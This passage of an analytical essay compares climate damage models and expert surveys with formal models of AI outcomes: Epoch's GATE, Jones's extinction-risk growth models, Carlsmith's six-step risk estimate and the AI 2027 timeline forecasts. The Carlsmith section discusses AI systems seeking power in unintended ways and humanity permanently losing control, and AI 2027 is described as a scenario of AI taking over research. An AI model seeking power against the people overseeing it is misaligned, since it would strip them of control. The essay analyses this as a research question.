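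Folini's team could test the link from emissions to temperature because large climate models provided a benchmark, and other scientists had compared those models with the historical climate. There is no comparable benchmark for the link from 3 °C of warming to world output. A panel with members from every relevant field could still catch double counting, or a damage figure that conflicts with what physiologists know about heat. It could certify that a damage function is consistent with each field's knowledge, which would rule out some functions but leave many others.

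People who work on both sides of a link between models are best placed to improve it. Nappo describes a 2022 study by Köberle and colleagues on biofuel production in Brazil. In global models, the recommended energy mix for Brazil was much the same as for many other regions and gave too little weight to the country's established sugarcane and distilling industries. A regional model included those industries but left out savings that depended on what the rest of the world did. The researchers found these gaps by comparing the two kinds of model.

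However, most people who understand both the climate and the economics behind the link between temperature and world output build or use IAMs, so most qualified reviewers are modelers themselves. The IPCC faced this problem in 2005, when workshop participants objected that it had a potential conflict of interest because it both commissioned and assessed emissions scenarios. Many of the modelers also belonged to the working group that assessed the scenarios. The IPCC stopped commissioning scenarios in response, but it still needs the modelers' expertise to process and interpret the ones that teams submit.

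## Asking experts for the whole answer without a model

If hardly anyone outside the modeling groups can check the link between temperature and world output, a government might do better to drop the equations and ask a wide range of informed people what they expect. Each would combine the climate science and the economics in her own head. Asking specialists for numerical judgments by a set procedure is called *expert elicitation*. In 2015, Pindyck proposed using it instead of IAMs to estimate the SCC. He argues that IAMs already depend on expert opinion, but only the modeler's, because the modeler chooses the equations and parameters.

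### Pindyck's calculation

Pindyck wants to ask experts about catastrophes, which he thinks account for most of the SCC. For this purpose only the size of the economic loss matters, not whether it comes from extreme warming with moderate effects or moderate warming with extreme effects.

In his illustration, experts consider the world 50 years from now if governments adopt no new climate policies. They see a 20 percent chance that climate change costs 10 percent of output, a 10 percent chance that it costs 30 percent, and a 5 percent chance that it costs 50 percent. That leaves a 65 percent chance of no catastrophe. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.05 × 50, or 7.5 percent of output. The experts then estimate how much emissions would have to fall to rule out these outcomes. The SCC is the present value of avoiding them divided by the number of tons cut.

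The formulas in Pindyck's *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018) can complete the example. The output and emissions below are the DICE-2023 figures for 2015.

1. Suppose that output grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The expected loss starts at zero, reaches 7.5 percent after 50 years and levels off at about 19 percent. Averting it is worth 3.2 times current world output, or about $376 trillion.
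2. Suppose that emissions would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, and that the experts think they must shrink by 2 percent a year. Pindyck discounts the avoided tons at the same 4 percent, on the assumption that the cost of avoiding a ton stays constant. The total is 33 times current emissions, or about 1.2 trillion tons.
3. Dividing the dollars by the tons gives an SCC of about $310.

Discounting reduces both the dollars and the tons, so the discount rate matters less than in DICE. In the example, lowering the rate from 5 percent to 3 percent raises the estimate from about $270 a ton to $390, a factor of about 1.4, whereas the same change in DICE-2023 multiplies the SCC by 2.6.

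But the answer depends heavily on how the analyst counts the tons. In 2015, Pindyck suggested adding up the cuts over "50 or more years", without mentioning discounting. In this example, adding them up over 50 years gives $190 a ton, while 100 years gives $37. The experts' answers don't settle how to count them. Pindyck concedes that his method is also a model, but defends it as one that anybody can follow, and a reader with a calculator can indeed find this problem in a few minutes.

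His result is also a different quantity from the SCC in DICE, which is the harm from one more ton. Pindyck calculates the average benefit per ton of a program that cuts more than a trillion tons. If the first half of the cuts prevented most of the harm, the average would be too low for those tons and too high for the rest. He prefers the average partly because no expert can say what would happen if emissions fell by a single ton. That is true, but using an average means that an expert who agreed with DICE about everything could still end up with a different SCC.

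### The disagreement among Nordhaus's experts

Nordhaus had tried expert elicitation himself, soon after he published DICE. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 natural and social scientists about the economic effects of warming and found an enormous range of estimates. He asked each of them for a low, a middle and a high estimate of the loss in several scenarios. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later published the answers of the 18 people who completed this part. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy: Quantifying Uncertainties for Damages and Optimal Carbon Taxes*, give these average middle estimates:

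| Respondents | Loss from 3 °C by 2090 | Loss from 6 °C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| All 18 | 3.6% | 10.4% |

The natural scientists expected nearly nine times as much damage at 3 °C as the mainstream economists. However, the natural scientists' averages exactly match the averages of just two people's answers in the published list, one expecting a loss of 5 percent and the other 21 percent. The survey is therefore good evidence that informed people disagreed, but not of what natural scientists in general believed.

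Some of the disagreement may have been about values. Roughgarden and Schneider found that respondents who expected large losses tended to put more of those losses outside the national accounts, which exclude things like the loss of a species. An ecologist and an economist could expect the same damage to a forest and still give very different percentages.

Nordhaus used the answers to test how sensitive DICE was to damages, but left out the three highest and the three lowest. On the published list, leaving them out halves the average loss at 3 °C, from 3.6 to 1.8 percent. Dropping extreme answers is a common precaution against careless ones, but here it removed the answers of every natural scientist.

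Roughgarden and Schneider instead used all 18 respondents' answers in DICE. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, averaged the distributions with equal weight, and ran the model a thousand times with damage functions drawn at random from the combined distribution. The recommended tax for 1995 had been about $5 per ton of carbon in the original DICE. Over the thousand runs it averaged $40, and in 5 percent of them it exceeded $193. About a third of the increase came from the experts' higher average damage estimate. The rest arose because the model responds nonlinearly, so a few very pessimistic answers raised the tax far more than optimistic ones lowered it. A survey that reported only the average loss would have missed this second effect.

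They did not present the pooled distribution as a consensus, and expected several respondents to disagree strongly with it. They cited researchers who argue that analysts should never pool groups whose basic assumptions differ, but pooled the groups anyway because they were so small. They also reported separate results. When they used only the natural scientists' middle estimates, the carbon tax was about six times the original.

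### Larger surveys

The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University later surveyed far more people than Nordhaus had. For *Expert Consensus on the Economics of Climate Change*, Howard and Sylvan (2015) invited 1,103 economists who had published on climate change in leading journals, and 365 completed the survey. On average, they expected warming of 3 °C by 2090 to cost about 10 percent of world output. They put the chance of losing at least 25 percent at more than one in five, compared with an average of under 5 percent in Nordhaus's survey.

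For *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (Howard and Sylvan 2021), the institute invited 2,169 economists, and 738 took part. Their median estimate of the loss from 3 °C in 2075 was 5 percent. The median in the 2015 survey was also 5 percent, and the mean fell only from 9.2 to 8.5 percent between the two. But the headline figure was a mean in 2015 and a median in 2021, so someone who compared the two could wrongly conclude that economists had become much less worried. A modeler who wants to know what economists think has to choose between the mean and the median, and the mean is nearly double the median.

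The sample was also smaller than it looks, because only 212 to 342 people answered the forecasting questions, at most 16 percent of those invited. Howard and Sylvan found no sign that particular subgroups were more likely to answer, and the estimates of early and late respondents did not differ.

Pindyck ran his own survey in 2016 and describes it in a draft of his 2019 article. He searched for the most cited publications on climate change in five research areas and contacted 6,833 of the people who wrote them. He asked for the probability that climate change would lower world output in 2066 by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, and for the growth rate of emissions that would prevent a loss of 20 percent or more. About 1,000 people replied. He discarded about 400 replies, mostly because they were incomplete or made no sense, and 534 remained after he also removed outliers.

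Pindyck calculated an SCC for each of 386 people who answered enough of the questions. The average was $291 a ton overall, $174 among economists and $316 among climate scientists. The official US figure at the time was about $40. Almost a third of the individual results were below $100, and a few were above $1,000. He used the same 3 percent discount rate for everyone, so this spread came mainly from differing opinions about how likely large losses were.

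He also pooled the answers within each group, which required fitting a curve to the probabilities. He tried four curves and dropped one that fitted poorly. Of the other three, the gamma curve makes extreme losses least likely and the fat-tailed Fréchet curve makes them most likely.

| Curve | Economists | Climate scientists | Respondents confident in their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | $149 | $200 | $108 |
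| Lognormal | $262 | $260 | $135 |
| Fréchet | $348 | $270 | $138 |

The three curves fit the economists' answers almost equally well, but the SCC more than doubles between the first and the last. The choice of curve also determines which field appears more worried. Pindyck had objected to IAMs because no data could show which damage function was right, and his alternative has the same problem.

The confident respondents were those who rated their confidence in the probabilities at 3 or more out of 5. After dropping further outliers from this group, Pindyck got $80 to $100 a ton. He says that the survey cannot supply the true SCC, but concludes that the official figure was well below what most experts' beliefs implied.

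### Whether the respondents know more than the models

Surveys can include harms that no modeler has managed to put into an equation. In the 2021 survey, the median estimate of the loss from 3 °C of warming was 6 percent if the world reached it by 2050 and 4 percent if it took until 2100. DICE gives the same percentage in both cases. When Howard and Sylvan asked what had most changed the economists' views in the past five years, 52 percent chose extreme weather, well ahead of new research. Many respondents were therefore using evidence that did not come from an IAM, though it came from a world that had warmed by little more than 1 °C.

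Their answers for very high temperatures give less reason to think they know something the models leave out. The median loss at 7 °C was 20 percent. The version of DICE then in use gave about 12 percent at 7 °C and 2.1 percent at 3 °C. The economists' estimates were therefore 2.4 times the DICE figure at 3 °C but only 1.7 times at 7 °C, although DICE's critics expect its error to be largest at high temperatures. The 7 °C scenario was set in 2220, so respondents may have allowed for more time to adapt. They may also have started from DICE or a similar model and adjusted upward. The survey would have made this easier, because it described each scenario using temperatures and output from DICE.

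Pindyck did not ask his respondents how they reached their answers. He accepts that some may have relied on IAMs, and says this doesn't matter because he chose them for their established expertise. But it matters a great deal to anyone using the survey to check the models, because probabilities taken from DICE are not independent evidence for DICE.

Howard and Sylvan defend averaging by citing research in which groups of experts forecast changes in the US economy, or a country's peak rainfall runoff, better than individual experts did. An average works well when people make different mistakes that cancel out, but climate economists, like the modelers, share much of their training. The successful groups also forecast quantities that somebody later measured, whereas nobody has measured the loss at 3 °C.

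Pindyck's questions also span several fields. The probability of losing a fifth of world output depends on how the climate responds, how heat affects production and how societies cope, so both climate scientists and economists have to go beyond their own fields to answer. Many of the scientists in the Exeter study were reluctant to do this. Only about 9 percent of the people Pindyck contacted gave usable answers. If the rest included those most aware of what they did not know, the survey missed some of the people whose judgment would have been most useful.

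### Whose answer counts

An analyst who averages across fields has to decide how much weight each field gets. Pindyck contacted people in each field in proportion to its share of highly cited publications, which made economists a small minority. Giving economists and natural scientists equal weight would lower his average SCC from $291 to about $245. Howard and Sylvan surveyed only economists, so natural scientists had no weight. Each rule is defensible, but the choice of whom to survey affects the answer.

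Giving each part of the question to its own specialists, as the National Academies committee proposed, would avoid much of this weighting, but someone would still need a model to combine the parts. Asking experts for the whole answer avoids the model, but it requires them to judge fields they haven't studied.

### Keeping the model and asking for its inputs

Howard and Sylvan (2016), in *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd*, propose keeping the models and using surveys to set their most uncertain inputs. They agree with Pindyck that the official SCC depended too much on the opinions of the four economists who built DICE, PAGE and FUND. But they think he goes too far in discarding the models, because each economist would then have to work out unaided how emissions cause warming, how warming causes damage and how damage reduces welfare.

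They tried this with the 2013 version of DICE, replacing its damage estimate and discount rate with values from the 2015 survey. In most of their scenarios the SCC rose more than tenfold. The increase is less surprising given that, in DICE-2023, assuming a loss of 9 percent at 3 °C multiplied the SCC by 2.5, and lowering the discount rate from 4 to 2 percent more than tripled it. Because the model keeps the two inputs separate, a reader can use the economists' damage estimate without accepting their discount rate.

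The method still relies on people's opinions about damage, the input nobody can vouch for. According to the 2021 survey report, the National Academies recommended expert elicitation for some parts of the SCC calculation but cautioned against using it for damages. The respondents also have to express their views through DICE's equations. In 2021, 76 percent of them thought climate change was likely to slow long-run economic growth. DICE has no parameter for that, so a survey that only sets the model's existing inputs leaves that belief out.

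### What each method makes visible

Suppose two of Pindyck's respondents each see a 10 percent chance of losing a fifth of world output. One expects the climate to respond very strongly to carbon dioxide, and thinks the economy could cope with anything less. The other expects moderate warming but thinks food supplies would fail. New evidence that the climate is less sensitive than scientists feared should change the first person's answer but not the second's. Pindyck deliberately did not ask about causes, so nobody reading his results could tell which answers to revise.

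In DICE, the same evidence would change one parameter, and anyone could recalculate the SCC. The model shows what each assumption contributes, but its central estimate of $53 does not show how many informed people reject those assumptions. The surveys show that many economists expect the damage at 3 °C to be well above 3.1 percent, and that climate scientists tend to expect more damage than economists do. Howard and Sylvan's approach can show the spread of opinion on each input and its effect on the SCC, but it does not show the respondents' reasons unless someone asks for them.

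Interviewers could ask experts to explain their estimates. Pindyck acknowledges that a proper elicitation would include interviews, with follow-up questions to catch misunderstandings, but he lacked the resources and couldn't trace his respondents because he had promised them confidentiality. In his survey, the climate scientists' average estimate of the most likely loss in 2066 was 12 percent, more than twice what DICE-2023 projects for 2100 under current policies. An interviewer could ask each scientist whether their estimate differs from DICE's because of the warming they expect, the damage they expect per degree or harms that DICE omits. Climate scientists could then check the answers about warming, and researchers who study crops or health could check many of those about damage.

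## Formal models that combine fields to estimate AI outcomes

Surveys about AI catastrophe also leave out the respondents' reasons. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, known as existential risk, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A researcher who answered 10 percent might think powerful AI is almost certain but fairly safe, or unlikely but very dangerous. Economists, a philosopher and a group of forecasters have built formal models that keep such beliefs separate. Only one of four prominent examples produces a probability of catastrophe.

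### GATE and the automation of work

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model in March 2025. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI calls it an integrated assessment model, because it joins computer science with economics. Users can simulate how quickly AI would take over human work and what that would do to output, consumption and investment. The model has three modules:

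1. The AI development module turns spending into *effective compute*, the amount of calculation available for AI after allowing for better software. If a dollar of hardware performs H calculations a year, and better software makes each one worth S of the old ones, the dollar buys H × S of effective compute a year. Spending on research raises both H and S.
2. The automation module turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. Developers can use compute to train a more capable system or to run an existing one for longer on each task. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a hundredfold increase in running time extends a system's abilities as much as a tenfold increase in training would.
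3. The macroeconomic module is a standard growth model in which labor and capital produce output, and AI gradually replaces the labor. Part of the output pays for more chips and research, which starts the cycle again.

A planner in GATE chooses how much to save and how to divide investment between AI and everything else to maximize the present value of consumption. The planner in DICE similarly maximizes a welfare function. Users of GATE can make the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires. They can also include AI research that benefits people who did not pay for it, which leads society to invest too little. GATE has no corresponding setting for AI research that harms people who did not pay for it.

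GATE's result probably depends most on how much effective compute it would take to automate all tasks. Nobody can measure this, because nobody has automated them all. Epoch AI cites estimates that better software halves the compute needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, if the true requirement were ten times the assumed one, software progress alone would take about 2.5 to 4.5 years to make up the difference. The economists who will use GATE cannot check the assumed requirement, and an AI engineer can do little more than extrapolate from the tasks AI already does.

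Epoch AI acknowledges other limitations of the model. The AI module leaves out the supply of data and treats all software progress as a single quantity. The automation module has a fixed list of tasks, although new kinds of work might appear as old ones disappear. The macroeconomic module omits productivity growth that doesn't come from AI. Epoch AI called the release an initial step and planned to update the model regularly.

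None of these limitations concerns accidents, misuse or loss of control. As Epoch AI describes them, GATE's three modules and two additions contain no term for a catastrophic loss. AI can put people out of work in the model, and a user can assume that they never find another job, but it cannot kill anyone or destroy any output. GATE is therefore like DICE without the damage function. Its planner would never slow AI down to reduce danger, so a reader who took the resulting growth path as advice would be ignoring the risk of catastrophe. GATE can still help with questions about investment and jobs, which Epoch AI built it to study.

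### Growth against extinction in Jones's models

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses growth models that include extinction to study how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. It combines growth economics, the study of how people value their own safety, and AI forecasting, though Jones uses illustrative numbers for the risk rather than a forecast. The figures here are from the 2023 working paper; the published version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

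The planner chooses T, the number of years to run the AI, so as to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first part is the probability of surviving T years when the chance of extinction is δ (delta) per year. The second part is the wellbeing of the survivors, whose consumption has grown from c₀ at a rate g. Jones sets g at 10 percent, about five times the usual American growth rate. The solution takes a few steps:

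1. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent but puts everyone's life at risk.
2. To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, or roughly $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.
3. The planner should keep going as long as that ratio is below g/δ. With a risk of 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the ratio has risen from 6 to 10.
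4. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar means less to them while their lives are still worth living. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), Jones's name for the parameter η in DICE, which sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar shrinks.

If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If γ is 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57 percent, so the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4 percent risk.

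The difference arises because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is 2 but not when it is 1. At 2, no amount of consumption can raise a person's wellbeing more than one sixth above that of an average American today, so there is little to gain from a gamble. In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk when it adopts AI and then grows faster permanently. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case. The row for 1.5, the value used in DICE, comes from putting that value into Jones's formulas.

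| γ | Total risk accepted at 1% a year | One-time risk, 10% growth | One-time risk, infinite consumption | One-time risk, 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for one-time risks) | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 27% |

Stern and Nordhaus argued over this parameter, which has the opposite effect on caution in Jones's model. A low value in DICE favors more caution about the climate because losses to richer people in the future count for more, whereas in Jones's model it makes the planner more willing to risk everyone's life because gains to richer people count for more. Someone who chose Stern's value of 1 out of concern for future generations would therefore have to accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in Jones's model. Jones finds the results for low values of γ unappealing,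 at least when the potential gain is infinite consumption, and notes that many economists prefer values above 1.

The last column shows that lower mortality has an even larger effect. If AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to half a percent, so that people lived for 200 years on average, the planner with a γ of 2 would accept a risk of 29 percent instead of 5. The ceiling on consumption does not apply to longer lives, and Jones describes mortality and extinction as being "in the same units". In that case, a planner who cares more about the future accepts more risk. With very little discounting, infinite consumption and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk is 3 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged and 91 percent if AI halves it. The assumption that AI halves mortality, which Jones introduced for illustration, therefore matters more than the choice between a γ of 2 and a γ of 3.

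The result also depends heavily on the yearly risk, and Jones says his figures for it are "completely made up". If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below today's ratio of 6, so the planner should never start the AI, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. If the risk is half a percent a year and γ is 1, the planner should, under the same equations, run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction.

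The answer also depends on whose wellbeing the planner considers. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her annual consumption. At the 2 percent risk that rules out any use of AI for the average American, she would favor running it for about five years. Jones concludes more generally that poorer people have more reason to gamble, but his planner, like the one in DICE, serves a single representative person.

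Jones presents the models as a way to see how the case for stopping AI changes with the setup, and they do this well. Few people would have guessed that infinite consumption is worth so little, or that a longtermist could accept a 91 percent risk. He does not claim to show whether anyone should stop AI, and he lists what he left out, including spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. His planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people would disagree.

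### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 paper takes up one of those omissions. It assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much of its income society should spend on making it safer. In the model, people give up some consumption for about ten years, and the spending lowers a one-time risk of extinction at the end. Jones gives a simple version of the result:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

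Here s is the share of income to spend, and effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. With values that Jones considers cautious, the right side is 0.01 × 1 percent × 180, or 1.8 percent. The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones gives no weight to future generations at this stage, so the result does not depend on a view about what we owe them.

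The full calculation gives a much larger figure. Jones's baseline assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that spending could in principle remove half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
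| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as another present-sized population | 29.5% |

Halving the risk has the same effect on spending as halving the value of a life, because the equation for spending contains only their product, multiplied by the share of the risk that is avoidable. Regulators can estimate the value of a life from decades of evidence on how much people pay to avoid small dangers, but there is no such evidence for the other two numbers. Very effective spending can also lower the justified amount below the baseline, since society then needs less of it to remove most of the danger. A reader could easily have missed this useful result without the equations.

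The model calculates an optimal level of spending for almost any estimate of the risk. At the 5 percent risk that many AI researchers gave in the survey, the baseline equation implies spending roughly a third of GDP every year for a decade. At 0.1 percent, the optimal amount is zero. Jones compares his result with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. The comparison makes large sums seem less absurd, but he concedes that nobody thinks the response to Covid was optimal.

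Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. As with the official social cost of carbon, the share of runs that favor spending reflects the ranges the modeler chose and is not the probability that the spending is worthwhile. The simulations support the weaker conclusion that someone who thinks the risk is around 1 percent, and that money can reduce it noticeably, has good reason to want spending of at least 1 percent of GDP.

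### Carlsmith's six steps

Jones needs an estimate of the risk from elsewhere, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to produce one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) splits the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain by acquiring power.

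| Claim | Probability | Some of Carlsmith's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Forecasts of AI progress by colleagues and other experts |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning helps with many tasks, but narrower systems might be enough |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Developers do not directly control a system's goals, but testing may expose many problems |
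| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Careless developers will take risks, but earlier accidents may serve as warnings |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | The situation would be dire, but society might still respond in time |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He had not thought about this one very much |

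Carlsmith estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5.1 percent by multiplying probabilities for six claims (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95). The claims draw on AI engineering, economics, international politics and ethics, and he combines them with one multiplication, where DICE uses equations. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six claims.

Small changes to Carlsmith's inputs can greatly change the overall probability. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 5 percentage points gives 8 percent, raising them by 10 points gives 12 percent, and lowering them by 10 points gives 1.8 percent. Few people could say why they believe 40 percent and not 50, so two readers who agree with nearly everything Carlsmith wrote could reach results that differ by a factor of six. When he tried low and high inputs himself, the results ranged from about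 1 to about 40 percent, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood.

Carlsmith's total is most sensitive to the two claims he put at 40 percent, on the difficulty of building safe systems and on whether the damage would grow into a complete loss of control. Raising either by ten percentage points raises the total by a quarter, while the same increase for the claim about incentives raises it by an eighth. An AI engineer could in principle be a component expert on the difficulty of building safe systems. Whether the damage would keep growing is a smaller question than the one Carlsmith divided up, but it is still composite, because it depends on what the systems can do, how firms compete and how governments respond.

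Carlsmith discusses several ways in which multiplying probabilities can mislead. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate. Someone who never gives a step more than 90 percent cannot get more than 53 percent from six steps, or 28 percent from twelve. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier claims have already come true when estimating the later ones. If two claims are each 40 percent likely but are always true together, the chance of both is 40 percent, but an analyst who forgot the connection would put it at 16 percent.

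To guard against such effects, he restated the argument with three claims instead of six. The shorter version again gave about 5 percent, but this is a weak check because he had tried to make the two versions agree. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, and he expected this to bias his judgment.

In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He had divided the original estimate into six claims to make disagreements easy to locate, but the note gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell whether he had come to expect AI sooner or to think it harder to control.

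In one sense the calculation restates its assumptions, since anyone can do it by hand and the result is unsurprising. This simplicity also makes it hard to misuse. A reader who thinks 40 percent is far too high for a complete loss of control can change it to 4 percent, which lowers the final estimate to half a percent.

### The AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

In 2025 members of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, and a model of when AI would surpass human programmers. The model relied on METR's measurements of the longest programming tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and calls the longest length the time horizon. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons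 until the horizon was long enough for AI to replace programmers.

They gave considerable weight to the possibility that the trend was superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). In another copy of the critique, he described himself as a computational physicist who was "certainly no expert" on AI and said he would try to keep to what he knew. That was sensible, because the main faults he alleged were in the mathematics and the code, which ran to only about 300 lines. He objected most to the superexponential curve, which he considered unjustified.

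According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another blogger, titotal also found that the curve the forecasters had shown the public was not the one in their simulations. The blogger who wrote the response had already set the chance of superexponential growth close to zero in his own experiments with the code because he found it suspicious. The forecasters updated their model in early June, but titotal thought most of his objections still applied.

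In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters conceded "important limitations and a few outright errors". They fixed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, which moved the median date for one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. But in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, they disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that the model was bad. They argued that the only alternative to modeling is intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They compared *AI 2027* to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a war without predicting its course.

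*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, an outside assessment, finds that many of the disagreements are about how closely a model's graphs should match past data, and argues that titotal demands too close a match in several places. Even so, correcting the model moved its date by more than two years. A reader in the spring of 2025 could not have known that the forecast was so fragile, and would probably have trusted it more because it came from a simulation. The reply is right that intuition alone would have been harder to correct, since titotal and Johnson could find the errors only because the forecasters had published the model.

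Lifland, one of the forecasters, had a median of 2030 when the model's output was December 2028, because he allowed for mistakes nobody had found yet. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

### The current AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of 2025. The new one combines measurements of AI ability with an economic account of research in which computing power, human labor and help from AI all speed up progress. Its main output is a date for the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. It then estimates how much longer AI will take to match top experts at almost every mental task.

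According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters had switched to a newer set of METR measurements and added three new AI systems. They also shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo alone lowered the length of the tasks an AI must complete with 80 percent reliability to count as an automated coder, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's AI system Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

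As a rough example of how much each change matters, suppose AI can now complete one-hour tasks with that reliability and a working year is 2,000 hours.

- With a three-year requirement and a doubling time of 5.5 months, AI gets there in 69 months.
- A doubling time of 4 months shortens this to 50 months.
- Cutting the requirement to one year shortens it again, to 44 months.

The faster trend therefore brings the date forward by 19 months and the lower requirement by only 6. Lifland's date also moved about as far as Kokotajlo's without Lifland lowering the requirement. Most of the shift came from measurements, though critics could fairly object that Kokotajlo changed the requirement partway through. In the example, the automated coder arrives in late 2029, so Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date seems to depend on the trend speeding up.

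The forecasters came to doubt this method themselves. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, say that it has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. They added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, starts from how much AI speeds up programmers' work:

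months left = doubling time × log₂((final speedup − 1) / (present speedup − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programming twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make programming 20 times as fast. With these inputs, the formula predicts an automated coder in 21 months, or May 2028. The final speedup is a guess, but raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The date depends far more on the present speedup. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, although METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of 4 times. If the other inputs stay the same, a present speedup of 4 moves the predicted date to September 2027, and 1.04 moves it to the spring of 2030.

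Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. By Goldman's test, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. They also say that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability seems "increasingly fraught", and GATE depends on much the same idea.

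Until recently, the model's equations also omitted the time developers need to retrain an AI system when they discover a better method. Adding this time lowered the model's estimate of the chance of very fast progress. The modelers adjust for other omissions by judgment, as Barrage and Nordhaus did with climate damage. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowered his modeled chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent. In the same update, the forecasters clarified that their dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that expects to regulate AI should not read them as predictions.

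Unlike the builders of DICE, these forecasters will soon learn whether they were right. They already compare events with *AI 2027*, and estimated in August that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Their clearest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI. They also judged that China had not yet concentrated its AI projects as the scenario described. Predicting dates accurately would not show that they understand what happens after AI can do its own research.

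### Which outputs bear on the probability of catastrophe

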